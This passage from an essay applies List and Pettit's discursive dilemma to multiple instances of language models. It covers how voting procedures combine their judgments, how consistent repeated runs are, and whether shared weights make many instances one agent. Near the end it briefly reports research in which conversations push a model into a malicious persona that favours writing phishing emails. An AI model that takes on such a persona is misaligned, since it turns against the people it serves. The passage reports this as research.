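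Suppose that an instance accepts both premises with probability 0.4, only p with probability 0.3 and only q with probability 0.3. On average, 70% of instances accept p, 70% accept q, and 40% accept both. Three instances fall into the dilemma exactly when there is one of each kind. This can happen in six ways, each with probability 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036, so the dilemma arises with probability 6 × 0.036 = 0.216.

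The dilemma becomes more likely as the number of instances grows. No instance in this example rejects both premises, so the group avoids the dilemma only if one of the three kinds of instance makes up more than half of the group. Among 101 instances, about 40 will typically accept both premises, and the chance that 51 or more do so is about 2%. The dilemma arises in almost all other cases, or about 98% of the time.

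The table compares this example with three of List's own cases. The first four columns give the probability that an instance holds each set of judgments, and the last three give the probability of the dilemma for groups of different sizes.

| Both | Only p | Only q | Neither | 3 instances | 11 instances | 101 instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 21.6% | 59.7% | 97.9% |
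| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% |
| 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 11.8% | 35.7% | 58.0% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 13.2% | 29.9% | 15.6% |

As a group grows, the share of members holding each set of judgments approaches the probability of that set. If p and q each have a probability above one half but their conjunction has a probability below one half, the dilemma becomes almost certain in a large enough group. If the conjunction's probability is above one half, the probability of the dilemma falls toward zero as the group grows. This is why 0.49 and 0.55 give similar results for three instances but very different results for 101.

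One of List's results shows that when many instances check a piece of work, most can reach the wrong overall verdict even though a majority is right about each criterion. Suppose that ten safety criteria must all be met, that all ten are met, and that each instance is right about each criterion 93% of the time, with independent errors. The probability that an instance judges all ten to be met is then 0.93 to the power of ten, or about 0.48. In a very large collection, an overwhelming majority will accept each criterion, but a narrow majority will conclude that the criteria are not all met. To avoid this with ten criteria, instances must be right about each one more than 93.3% of the time, and this threshold rises towards 100% as the number of criteria grows.

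The danger of a discursive dilemma depends heavily on errors being independent across premises. List points out that it falls drastically if a member who is right about one premise tends to be right about the others. Such a correlation is likely when one instance goes through a whole checklist, because its verdict on each criterion becomes part of the context in which it judges the next.

List cites some evidence about human voters, which he calls anecdotal, from a study of three related environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot. Voters passed two and defeated the third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. It would presumably have failed if put to a separate vote.

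### Whether copies agree too much for the dilemma to arise

Complete agreement would protect copies of one model from the discursive dilemma, but sharing the same weights does not guarantee it. If every instance holds the same consistent set of judgments, majority voting returns that set. The dilemma also requires disagreement about at least two premises. If every instance accepts q, then the instances that accept p are exactly those that accept "p and q", so the majorities cannot conflict.

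Copies can still disagree because their tokens are sampled randomly or because their contexts differ. For example, one reviewer may have read a complaint from a ward that the others have not seen. The question is how much copies disagree in practice.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the dilemma on language models. Researchers could easily run one by asking many instances of one model for their judgments on p, q and "p and q", and counting how often the majority judgments are jointly inconsistent. Dietrich and List mention combining several AI agents' inputs as a case of the aggregation problem, but their own results are theorems. Researchers have, however, measured how often repeated runs of one model disagree.

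The best evidence comes from law, where the dilemma began. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 cases in which a panel of American federal appeal judges had split two to one. They used a language model to reduce each case to five paragraphs, with new names and the best arguments for each side. They then asked three models which party should win, putting each question to each model 20 times in identical words. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of token choice, to zero. Even so, Claude 3.5 gave both answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

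A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found that they weighed the arguments differently but contained no unsound analysis. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and the models concluded that it did in some runs but not in others. The discursive dilemma requires this kind of disagreement about a premise. But the models were from 2024, and the researchers chose questions that had divided human judges.

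Newer models answer ordinary questions much more consistently. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports on 270 user questions about computer security, each asked ten times. It counts GPT 5.5 as consistent on 97.0% of them, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The standard was fairly lenient, since answers counted as consistent if a score for how far they implied one another averaged above one half. Some answers plainly contradicted each other. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, one run of Claude 4.7 said it guarantees both encryption and a check on the domain, while another said it guarantees only encryption.

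Certification exams produce even steadier results. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five repeated runs of the same model and prompt differed by at most 1.6 percentage points in overall score. But runs with the same score can differ in their individual answers, because each may miss different questions.

Agreement is lower when the task leaves room for judgment or the wording changes:

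- **Ratings of people.** In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models to rate traits such as intelligence from a text, five times for each prompt. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model, gave a stable rating on only 5% to 27% of prompts, depending on the trait and the dialect.
- **Rewording.** *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) covers multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each. Averaged over models, 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer from the same model.
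- **Long tasks.** *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of AI agents on identical inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 2.3 different sequences of actions per task, and Llama 3.1 70B took 4.2.

The result on rewording matters most for an organisation of instances, because an orchestrator that writes a separate brief for each subagent is in effect paraphrasing the question, even when they all have the same task.

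None of these figures directly gives the rate at which the dilemma occurs. Runs can disagree without causing one. For example, if 60 instances accept both premises and 40 accept neither, the majority's judgments are consistent. A dilemma can also occur when every run reaches the same conclusion. The three workers who considered the pay sacrifice all rejected it, so a researcher who compared only their conclusions would have recorded 100% agreement. The researcher would have had to record their judgments on the premises to find the dilemma.

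#### Shared weights and independence

List's calculation assumes that members judge independently, and sharing weights seems to violate this assumption. Researchers have described copies both as independent and as correlated. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models agents that answer the same question as separate draws from one distribution. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that the agents' errors can be highly correlated because the agents have common training, receive similar prompts and influence one another.

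These descriptions are compatible when the instances do not communicate. If every instance gets the same question in the same context, their answers are independent and have the same probabilities. This fits List's two assumptions better than any panel of human judges does. The answers are correlated across many questions because the weights make some questions easy and others difficult for every copy.

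The rate of the dilemma depends on how many questions are open for the model, meaning that its copies can differ on them. Suppose the copies always agree on half of the questions and have the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the other half. Three instances then fall into the dilemma 10.8% of the time instead of 21.6%, and 101 instances about 49% of the time. Adding copies cannot push the rate above one half, but it makes the dilemma nearly certain on the open questions.

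A weak correlation protects a group very little. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical study of when several agents outperform one, uses a correlation of 0.12 between two samples' failures as an illustration, roughly what a small pilot found. If all the instances matched that correlation by sharing a single draw 12% of the time and judging independently otherwise, the rate for three instances would fall only from 21.6% to 19%.

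Strong correlation protects consistency but undermines the case for voting, which rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. Under that theorem, a majority of independent voters who are each more often right than wrong becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) describes a proof by Estornell and Liu that when models' errors are highly correlated, majority voting can lock in a wrong answer. Ten copies that all misread the delivery records in the same way will give the supply office a coherent set of false beliefs. An operator who adds variety, for example by giving each reviewer different evidence, may catch the mistake but also makes the discursive dilemma more likely.

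#### When instances talk before they vote

Discussion might lead the instances to agree before they vote. List and Pettit note that the dilemma cannot arise if enough of the same members are in every majority, and discussion may produce that overlap. With language models, however, the agreement may exist only in what the instances write.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) studies agents that give up their own answer when they see that all their peers disagree. The researchers looked inside the models for the premise behind an agent's original answer. In three of the four models, some agents that had given in still represented the premise they no longer stated. This was true of all four when the researchers hid or removed the agent's own earlier answer. Strengthening the internal signal for that premise could restore the original answer in the Qwen models but not in the others, so a retained premise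 cannot always change what the agent does.

List and Pettit's theory is about judgments that members both hold and express, but an aggregation procedure for AI instances can count only what they express. If B is shown A's and C's votes for q and changes its own, the register will record unanimous support for q, and A's and B's votes will give the office a consistent case for switching suppliers. B may still have the premise that led it to doubt the rival, and a new instance given B's original context but not the others' votes could well doubt the rival again.

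## Procedures that make the judgments of many instances consistent

The register became consistent because B changed its mind and voted differently. An operator who would rather leave the votes alone can change the aggregation procedure instead. But by the 2002 theorem, any procedure that always gives consistent results must give up universal domain, anonymity, systematicity or some of the rationality that the theorem requires of the result.

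One set of judgments is enough to compare the drawbacks of the procedures. A, B and C again judge whether the glove manufacturer's deliveries are unreliable (p) and whether a rival can deliver enough gloves (q), and the office will switch suppliers only if both are true. A accepts both premises, B accepts only p, and C accepts only q.

| Procedure | Gives up | p | q | p and q | Similar AI system |
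|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based voting | Systematicity | accepts | accepts | accepts | Instances vote on each item of a checklist, and a program works out the verdict |
| Conclusion-based voting | Completeness | no view | no view | rejects | A program collects final answers and returns the most common one |
| Supermajority of more than two thirds | Completeness | no view | no view | no view | A panel refers the case to a person unless agreement is strong |
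| Sequential voting on p, then "p and q", then q | Systematicity | accepts | rejects | rejects | Later stages of a pipeline may not reopen earlier findings |
| Distance-based rule | Systematicity | tie | tie | tie | A program merges full reports into the nearest consistent one |
| Dictatorship of A | Anonymity | accepts | accepts | accepts | An orchestrator decides alone |

### Premises, conclusions and order

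Under premise-based voting, the reviewers vote only on p and q, and a program derives the rest. The office finds the deliveries unreliable and the rival able to deliver, each by two votes to one, so it switches, although B and C both think it should not. Systematicity fails because the office's judgment on the conjunction no longer depends on the reviewers' own judgments on it.

The operator could save work by giving each premise to a different reviewer. Procedures of this kind give up anonymity as well as systematicity, but List and Pettit welcome them in their 2011 book because they "capture a division of labor" (quoted in Alexander and Morley 2021, *Accounting for groups*). With three reviewers and two premises, there are six possible assignments, of which three lead the office to switch and three lead it to stay. If B judges p and C judges q, the office switches even though neither of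 them thinks that both premises are true.

Under conclusion-based voting, the reviewers vote only on whether both conditions hold, and the office stays with its manufacturer. A developer does the same thing by running a model several times on one question, keeping the most common final answer and discarding the reasoning. That is enough if nobody needs the reasons later. But if the manufacturer offers a discount for a longer contract, a new instance will need to know whether the manufacturer's deliveries are reliable, and the register has no entry on that.

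Under a supermajority rule, reviewers still vote on the premises, but the office accepts a proposition only if more than a simple majority accepts it. Requiring more than two thirds prevents the office from accepting p, q and "not both" together. Any three groups that each contain more than two thirds of the reviewers have at least one reviewer in common, and that reviewer would have to accept all three propositions, which a consistent reviewer cannot do. The required share rises with the number of propositions that can jointly conflict. In the earlier example, the ten safety criteria and the denial that all are met make eleven propositions, so the office would need more than ten elevenths of the votes, or about 91%, to guarantee consistency. A supermajority rule can also leave questions undecided. In the profile of A, B and C, each of the three propositions has exactly two thirds of the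 votes, so the office accepts none of them.

Sequential voting settles the propositions one at a time, with earlier decisions binding later ones. If the office starts with p, it accepts p by two to one. It then rejects the conjunction by two to one, which is compatible with accepting p. Together these decisions entail that q is false, so the office has to reject q although two of its three reviewers accept it. If it voted on q and then the conjunction, it would have to reject p instead, and if it voted on both premises first, it would accept all three propositions. These three results match the opinions of B, C and A respectively, so whoever sets the order decides which reviewer the office agrees with. Some orders have a rationale, as when a court treats constitutional questions as prior to questions of ordinary law. In a pipeline of AI instances, the order may depend only on which instance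 finished first.

### The nearest consistent set

Computer scientists developed belief merging to combine databases or sensor readings that contradicted one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* applies it to a court whose members' judgments match those of the three reviewers. The distance between two sets of judgments is the number of propositions on which they differ. The rule picks the consistent set with the smallest total distance from the members' sets.

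| Candidate for the office | Distance from A | Distance from B | Distance from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only p | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Only q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Neither | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The set that majority voting produces would have a total disagreement of only 3, but the rule excludes it because it is inconsistent. Three candidates, each of which is one reviewer's own opinion, tie at 4, so the office needs a further rule to choose between them. Minimising the largest single disagreement, a more egalitarian version of the same idea, doesn't help, because for each candidate, the reviewer who disagrees most does so on two propositions.

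Ties become rare in larger groups. If 40 of 101 reviewers share A's opinion, 31 share B's and 30 share C's, the totals are 122 for A's set, 140 for B's and 142 for C's, so the office accepts the conjunction although 61 reviewers reject it. Unlike premise-based voting, this rule does not treat some propositions as reasons for others, so it suits an operator who cannot say which propositions are the reasons. The rule also takes more computing. Ten independent criteria allow 1,024 consistent sets, and in the simplest version a program compares each set with every reviewer's report.

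### Holistic supervenience

Under premise-based, sequential and distance-based rules, the office's judgment on one proposition can depend on what the reviewers think about others. List and Pettit built their account of how groups depend on their members around this feature, first in *Group agency and supervenience* (2006) and then in the 2011 book. They argue that the group's supervenience on its members has to be holistic, meaning "set-wise" and not "proposition-wise". The members' whole sets of judgments determine the group's judgment on a proposition, and their judgments on that proposition alone are generally not enough to determine it.

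Under premise-based voting, the same votes on a conjunction can lead to different decisions, depending on how members vote on the premises. In the original profile, A accepts "p and q" while B and C reject it, but the office accepts it because each premise has a majority. If B and C instead reject both premises, the votes on the conjunction stay the same, but p and q each lose by two to one and the office rejects the conjunction.

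A premise-based vote can commit a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. In List and Pettit's example, it would have committed three workers to a pay sacrifice they all opposed.

The reviewers' judgments determine the register's entries only after the operator has chosen a rule for combining them. Given the same opinions from the same three instances, the office switches under premise-based voting and stays under conclusion-based voting. In a firm, the rule depends partly on custom and on what people will accept, whereas in the supply office it may be a few lines of code that no reviewer has read.

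#### Does holism show a distinct agent?

For List and Pettit, holistic dependence explains how a group can have a mind of its own, with judgments that are not a copy of its members', even though nothing exists beyond the members and their organisation. Their critics accept the dependence but deny that much follows from it. List and Pettit note that groups must often believe what few members believe, and that a group's belief on one proposition often depends on members' attitudes to others. They infer that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals and that one cannot predict them from facts about the members. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that this inference is invalid. In the supply office, for example, anyone who has the three reviewers' opinions and the rule can work out the register in a few seconds.

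Alexander and Morley reach a similar conclusion by reconstructing the argument step by step. They think it needs the premise that a group is reducible to its members only if systematicity holds. They object that a group without systematicity may still be explained through its members, even if the explanation is harder to give. They grant that the premise is tempting, because a group is easiest to explain when its view on each question depends only on its members' views on that question. They also studied how an international regulatory board made its judgments, and they argue that each of the theorem's conditions can fail there in ways that make sense at the level of individual members. They allow that irreducible group agents are conceivable, but put the burden of proof on anyone who says that real ones exist.

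List and Pettit wrote in 2011 that we have "little chance" of keeping track of a group agent if we think about it member by member. Alexander and Morley say this could mean only that the task is impractical. If so, the claim is weaker for AI instances, because an operator can rerun the rule on the logged votes.

Holism rules out one deflationary reading, on which "the office believes that it should switch" is short for "most of its reviewers believe that it should", but it doesn't show that the office is an agent. A spreadsheet that multiplies experts' median estimate of output per worker by their median estimate of the workforce can return a GDP that no expert proposed, and nobody considers the spreadsheet an agent. The spreadsheet makes no use of the figure, whereas the office stores its judgment, and buyers who never met the reviewers place orders because of it. The case for a group agent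 rests on that later use, together with the office's standing goal of keeping the wards stocked. An office whose reviewers always agreed could have just as good a claim to be an agent, although its judgments would never differ from theirs.

### An orchestrator that decides alone

Giving up anonymity allows a dictatorship, in which the group's judgments are always those of one fixed member, but almost nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Dietrich and List that, for sets of connected questions like the court's, a procedure must be a dictatorship if it handles every profile, gives complete and consistent results, respects unanimous votes and judges each proposition only by the votes on it.

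The obvious AI example is an orchestrator that decides alone, like Hobbes's dictator. If A is the orchestrator, the office switches, and if B or C is, it stays. The register will be consistent as long as the orchestrator is, but a language model may not stay consistent over a long task.

There is a good case that only the orchestrator has beliefs here and that the other instances are its tools. List suggests that artificial systems with limited capacities and little autonomy may be better viewed as advanced tools than as autonomous agents, and a subagent that runs one search and returns a paragraph fits that description. The plan survives if an operator replaces the subagent, but not if the operator erases the orchestrator's context. On this view, the subagents are like a machine that tests a patient's blood, where the doctor relies on the result but we credit the diagnosis to the doctor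 alone.

The opposing case is that an orchestrator is not a dictator in the theorem's sense, because a dictator's judgment prevails whatever the others think, whereas an orchestrator asks for reports and changes its mind when it reads them. Suppose the orchestrator, A, doubts that the deliveries are unreliable but accepts that they are after reading B's report. The office thinks whatever A thinks if the judgments are recorded after A reads the report, but if they are recorded beforehand, the office has overruled A, and A has acted as the aggregation procedure. A is a less predictable procedure than a vote count, since the order or confident wording of the reports may sway it.

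A may also have only one sentence about late deliveries to support its belief, while the delivery records are in B's context. If the manufacturer disputes the finding, A cannot defend it without B or B's files. On a long job, the orchestrator may also run out of room in its context, so that a new instance has to take over from written notes. If the new instance keeps to conclusions it did not reach, the belief has outlasted the instance that formed it, as the entry on the glove manufacturer did between March and June.

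An operator can test whether a system's conclusions are preserved by its shared records and procedures by stopping the orchestrator halfway through and starting a new instance that has only those records. If they are, the new instance will continue from the old conclusions; if it starts from scratch, the conclusions were in the old orchestrator's context. The test needs a conclusion that fresh copies would not usually reach on their own, because a replacement with the same weights might otherwise reach it independently and appear to have inherited it. There is little reason to attribute beliefs to the group when one orchestrator runs the whole job and the subagents only report to it, but the case for doing so gets stronger as the orchestrator becomes replaceable.

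### Discussion as a procedure

The theorem applies only if a procedure has to handle every possible profile. Majority voting gives consistent judgments when the members' opinions form a suitable pattern. In the best-known pattern, the members can be ordered in a line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The majority then always agrees with the member in the middle, whose judgments are consistent, so the majority's judgments are consistent too.

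Copies that read the same evidence and differ only in how strict they are would form such a line. A, B and C cannot form one, because A would have to stand at one end as the only reviewer who accepts the conjunction, and either B or C would then stand between A and the other reviewer who shares one of A's premises. List and Pettit doubted in 2011 that groups can rely on their members' judgments lining up in this way, since each member has its own exposure to the world. Discussion might help, and developers do have instances debate before they answer. But discussion can also push the members' views in a particular direction, which a vote count cannot do.

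Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, measured such a change. They gave language models moral dilemmas, many of them about whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. In the solo condition, a copy wrote an argument and rated the decision from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In the group condition, two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma over six rounds. The researchers told them to work towards a consensus and to adjust their opinions if the arguments warranted it. Each copy gave a rating in every round, then wrote a private reflection with a final rating. The researchers ran each trial three times, on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B, QwQ and GPT-4.1.

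On personal dilemmas, where someone has to harm the victim directly, the groups found the harmful choice more acceptable than solo copies did. The estimated odds of a rating above any given point were about 1.8 times as high in triads as in solo copies (a log-odds shift of 0.572) and about twice as high in pairs (0.712). The difference between pairs and triads was not statistically significant, and neither was any change on impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, as in flipping a switch. All six models shifted, with the largest effect in Gemma 3, but GPT-4.1 shifted significantly only in triads.

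In one sample discussion between two copies, the first six ratings were 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each copy praised the other's reasoning, added a consideration on the same side, and then raised or kept its rating.

Merely pooling the copies' separate judgments would move the ratings towards their average but leave that average about the same. Keshmirian and colleagues rightly conclude that the copies did more than pool their judgments. There is some doubt about the cause, because a solo copy answered only once, so the comparison does not separate the effect of having partners from the effect of writing at length about the dilemma. The newest models tested date from April 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

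Human groups show a similar shift, which one study of people traced to greater sensitivity to consequences. The explanation for the models' shift is unsettled. On a standard questionnaire, groups from five of the six models endorsed harming people as a means to an end significantly more than solo copies did. The paper also reports a rise in impartial concern for everyone's welfare when the models' results are pooled, but its results for each model show no significant rise on that scale and a significant fall for three of them.

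The copies' own final ratings moved too, so the group has no view apart from its members' and the shift is not a sign of a group agent. The shift still matters to anyone who uses discussion to make a register consistent. An operator who records votes only after the discussion can't tell whether the copies resolved a disagreement or persuaded one another of something few of them would have said alone. Collecting votes before the discussion as well would show which happened.

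### Accuracy and shared errors

Every judgment in a consistent register can be wrong, so an operator also needs to know which procedure is more likely to get the facts right. Suppose each of three reviewers is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. If both premises are true, premise-based voting reaches the right conclusion about 61% of the time and conclusion-based voting about 49%. If just one premise is true, conclusion-based voting does better, at about 89% against 83%, partly because reviewers can reject the conjunction for the wrong reason. With very many reviewers, premise-based voting is almost certain to be right, whichever premises are true. Conclusion-based voting is almost certain to be wrong when both premises are true, because each reviewer then accepts the conjunction with probability 0.49.

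These figures depend on independent errors, as the Condorcet jury theorem does, and copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. Let r be the average correlation between two copies' errors across questions. The average of n votes then varies as much as the average of this many independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If one vote has variance v, the average of m independent votes has variance v/m, and the average of n votes with pairwise correlation r has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting these equal gives the formula m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). At r = 0.5, 100 copies count as about two independent votes (100/50.5). Adding more copies hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r.

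The reason is that some questions mislead the model. Suppose each copy is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. One copy scores 74%, the majority of three copies scores about 78%, and the majority of 101 scores 80%. Adding more copies cannot raise the score above 80%, because on the misleading questions a larger majority vote is more likely to be wrong. Across all the questions, the correlation between whether one copy is right and whether another is right is about 0.53, even though the copies' answers to any single question are independent draws.

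Few measurements of r exist for copies of one model, and the values vary with the task. The pilot behind *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* found an r of roughly 0.12, at which 100 copies would count as about eight independent votes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions suggest much higher values. If we assume that each model was right about half the time on these closely contested cases, r must have been at least the share of questions on which its 20 runs were unanimous, which was about 0.89 for Claude 3.5, 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Gemini 1.5. Twenty copies of any of these models would then count as fewer than two independent votes. GPT 5.5, a much newer model, answered ordinary security questions very consistently, so when one copy is wrong about such a question, the others usually will be too.

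Communication can make a panel less accurate. Suppose reviewers who are each right 70% of the time see one colleague's answer first, and each adopts it with some fixed probability instead of judging independently. If that probability is above about 29%, a mistake by the colleague lowers the others' chance of being right to below one half. A large panel deciding by majority vote will then almost always repeat the mistake, so its accuracy falls to the first reviewer's 70%. An orchestrator that includes its own guess in every brief may have the same effect.

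A low r is not enough to make a collection of instances an agent, since an outsider who polls a thousand independent instances has only a good survey. A high r weakens the argument from holism. If copies nearly always agree, the register will nearly always record what each of them thinks, and ascribing the belief to the office as well will seldom add anything. If the reviewers work from different evidence, their errors will be less alike, and the office will more often hold a judgment that most of them reject.

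## Whether shared weights make many instances one agent

Copies of one model share mistakes because they share weights. One could go further and say that the copies were a single agent all along, so that nobody has to combine their judgments to make one agent out of many. The argument has four steps:

1. An agent's beliefs and goals are its dispositions, that is, the ways it would respond to different situations.
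2. A model's weights fix the dispositions of its instances.
3. All instances of one model have the same weights, so they have one set of beliefs and goals.
4. Where there is one set of beliefs and goals, there is one agent.

If this is right, the eighteen Claudes that worked on the home network are one agent, and so are the million chats that recommended flying on a Tuesday, although no organisation connects them.

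### What the weights fix

Step 1 is a respectable view in the philosophy of mind. To believe that there is tea in the kitchen is, roughly, to be disposed to go there when you want tea, to say yes when someone asks if there is any, and to be surprised if the tin is empty. But dispositions can be general or particular. A traveller who trusts timetables is disposed to believe that her train leaves at nine if she reads that it does. Until she reads it, she doesn't believe that the train leaves at nine, and she won't leave the house at half past eight to catch it.

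The weights work like the traveller's trust in timetables. All instances of a model have in common the whole function p(· | c, θ), which covers every possible context c. But each instance already has a particular context, cᵢ. When it receives a new input x, such as a question from a buyer, it responds according to

p(· | cᵢ, x, θ)

With cᵢ fixed, this is a narrower function that depends only on x, and instances with different contexts usually have different functions. In the hospital supply office, a reviewer that has read a ward's complaint about late gloves may answer "unreliable" to a question that another reviewer with the same weights answers "reliable". Step 2 is true only of the general dispositions, but the particular ones lead to orders.

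A defender of unity could say that the single agent believes that if a ward has complained, the manufacturer is unreliable. All the reviewers have something like that belief, but it doesn't explain why one of them voted against the manufacturer. Explaining that vote also requires the belief that a ward has complained, which only the reviewer that read the complaint has.

Two instances may agree on far more than two siblings do, yet even their general dispositions depend partly on context. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review research on personas, which they define as stable, recognisable profiles of dispositions that can be interpreted as characters. Developers train a model to behave as a helpful assistant, but it can still adopt other personas. Conversations about risky financial advice, for example, can push a trained model into a broadly malicious persona without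 changing its weights. In one study, an internal signal that tracks how much a model favours a task was strong for creative writing and weak for phishing emails when the model behaved as the assistant, but strong for phishing when it was in the malicious persona.

Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment on the model Qwen 3 32B. They started from a conversation that had gradually led the model to claim that it was conscious. A model keeps an internal record of every token it has processed and uses it to produce the next one. Without changing the weights or the text of the conversation, the researchers edited this record, only in the model's own turns, to move it back towards the assistant. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. With the original record, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and with the edited record it called itself a "language model" every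 time. On twelve other questions, scored from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the other character), the average fell from 5.5 to 2.1.

They call these results preliminary, since they come from one model and one conversation. Still, the results count against step 2 even for traits as basic as how a model describes itself, because an instance's character comes partly from its own history.

### Two agents with the same beliefs

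Even if the weights gave all instances exactly the same beliefs and goals, step 4 would still fail. Imagine two women with the same memories, opinions and tastes, each in her own kitchen. Both want tea and believe there is some in the tin. When one makes a cup, the other is still thirsty. In philosophers' terms, the women are qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same thing).

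Arbel and colleagues borrow an account of what makes the women two thinkers from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher. On their summary of his view, mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact with one another, and with no others, in the way characteristic of mental states. One woman's thirst combines with her own belief about the tin, never with the other woman's, and sends her to the kitchen.

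The instances on the home network behave like the two women. Suppose instance 3 has found that channel 6 is congested, and instance 9 has been told to leave channel 6 if it is congested. If the finding and the instruction were in a single context, they would lead to a switch. Because they are in separate instances, nothing happens until someone passes a message, even though the instances share weights.

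Someone who says that the instances are one agent has a better argument than someone who says the same of two women who are exactly alike. An operator can run both instances from a single set of weights in one computer's memory, so they literally share a part, while the women only resemble each other. But the operator could load a second copy of the weights on another machine and move half the instances there. Apart from small numerical noise, the instances would behave as before, and it would be strange if the number of agents had doubled. If the defender of unity answers that there is still one agent, then the argument rests on exact likeness, which the two women also have.

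Messages let the instances' states interact, but people also exchange messages without becoming one thinker, partly because the recipient can doubt a message. An instance can likewise check a report and reject it. The separation between instances is weaker when an orchestrator copies its entire context to a new instance, because the new instance starts with the orchestrator's conclusions as its own earlier output. This effect lasts only until the two diverge.

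### Model, instance, thread or character

If the weights don't mark the boundary of the agent, we need another way to identify it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asks what a user is talking to in a conversation with a chatbot. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him discuss how we can interpret its behaviour without settling whether it really has a mind.

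One candidate for the thing we talk to is the model itself. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chalmers rejects this candidate because a model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation as the thing we talk to seems to, and it behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between servers and one chip can process many conversations at once.

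A third candidate is the virtual instance, which is simply an instance of the model running on one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares it to the shopping cart on a retailer's website, which people regard as real even though computers around the world keep track of its contents.

Chalmers prefers to identify the agent with the thread, the series of instances that take over a conversation's context from one another. Some services switch a conversation between a standard model and a slower one that reasons at greater length, and the user carries on as if talking to the same thing. The thread persists through such a switch, so on this account one agent can run on several sets of weights in turn.

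Beckmann and Butlin object that too little survives a change of model for one mind to continue. Researchers found that when Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", an internal representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line and steered the line towards that word. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would get the text but not that plan, and might well end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation probably contains two minds, one after the other. By contrast, when the same model moves to a new server, it recomputes nearly the same internal states from the transcript.

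Their point about internal states is also relevant to the argument from shared weights. A plan that an instance forms at one token shapes its later tokens, but it has no effect on an unconnected instance of the same model, even though the two share weights.

Another candidate is the character that the model plays. The philosopher Jonathan Birch regards characters as illusions in the user's mind, because several models on several machines may contribute to one conversation and there is nothing continuous behind the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) argues against him that it is at least plausible that characters have minds. Beckmann and Butlin develop the idea into two specific views. On the instance-persona view, a mind is the part of one instance that stays within a single persona. On the model-persona view,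 a mind is the set of mechanisms in the model that produces the persona, wherever the model is running.

Arbel and colleagues also consider swarms, in which instances replicate, merge and vanish. The instances may share the same goals, in which case the whole swarm might be the agent, or they may have competing goals.

The count depends heavily on this choice. The table gives the number of agents among the eighteen Claudes when all of them behave as the usual assistant, when the app moves one to another model halfway through, and when one instead drifts into a second persona.

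| The agent is | Eighteen Claudes | One changes model | One changes persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The persona in a given model | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The instance | 18 | 19 | 18 |
| A stretch of an instance in one persona | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| The thread | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The swarm, if it has common goals | 1 | 1 | 1, or 2 if the goals now differ |

#### The best version of the argument from weights

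The model-persona view repairs step 2 by claiming that weights fix one set of beliefs and goals for each persona, rather than one set overall. Beckmann and Butlin support it with the example of a user who becomes attached to a persona over a long conversation and then loses the account. If she starts again with the same model and brings out the same persona, it is natural to say that she has to some extent recovered the one she knew. They also cite the television series *Pantheon*, in which captors run several copies of an engineer's uploaded mind at once and wipe their memories every day. Viewers have little trouble thinking of all the copies as him.

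On this view, a single mind can believe both p and not-p, which is odd. This happens if two users give the same persona conflicting accounts of a recent event and each instance believes its own user. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this mind has many branches that grew from one starting point, and that contradictions between branches are no stranger than a person believing different things at different times.

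The comparison with a person is imperfect. When she changes her mind, the new belief replaces the old one and usually governs what she does from then on, but neither branch's belief replaces the other's. To predict what either instance will do, we need to know only which branch it is and what that branch believes. By List's test, under which we attribute beliefs to an entity when we cannot explain its conduct without them, the branches are the better candidates for agents. The persona may still help explain what the branches have in common, much as upbringing helps explain some of a family's habits.

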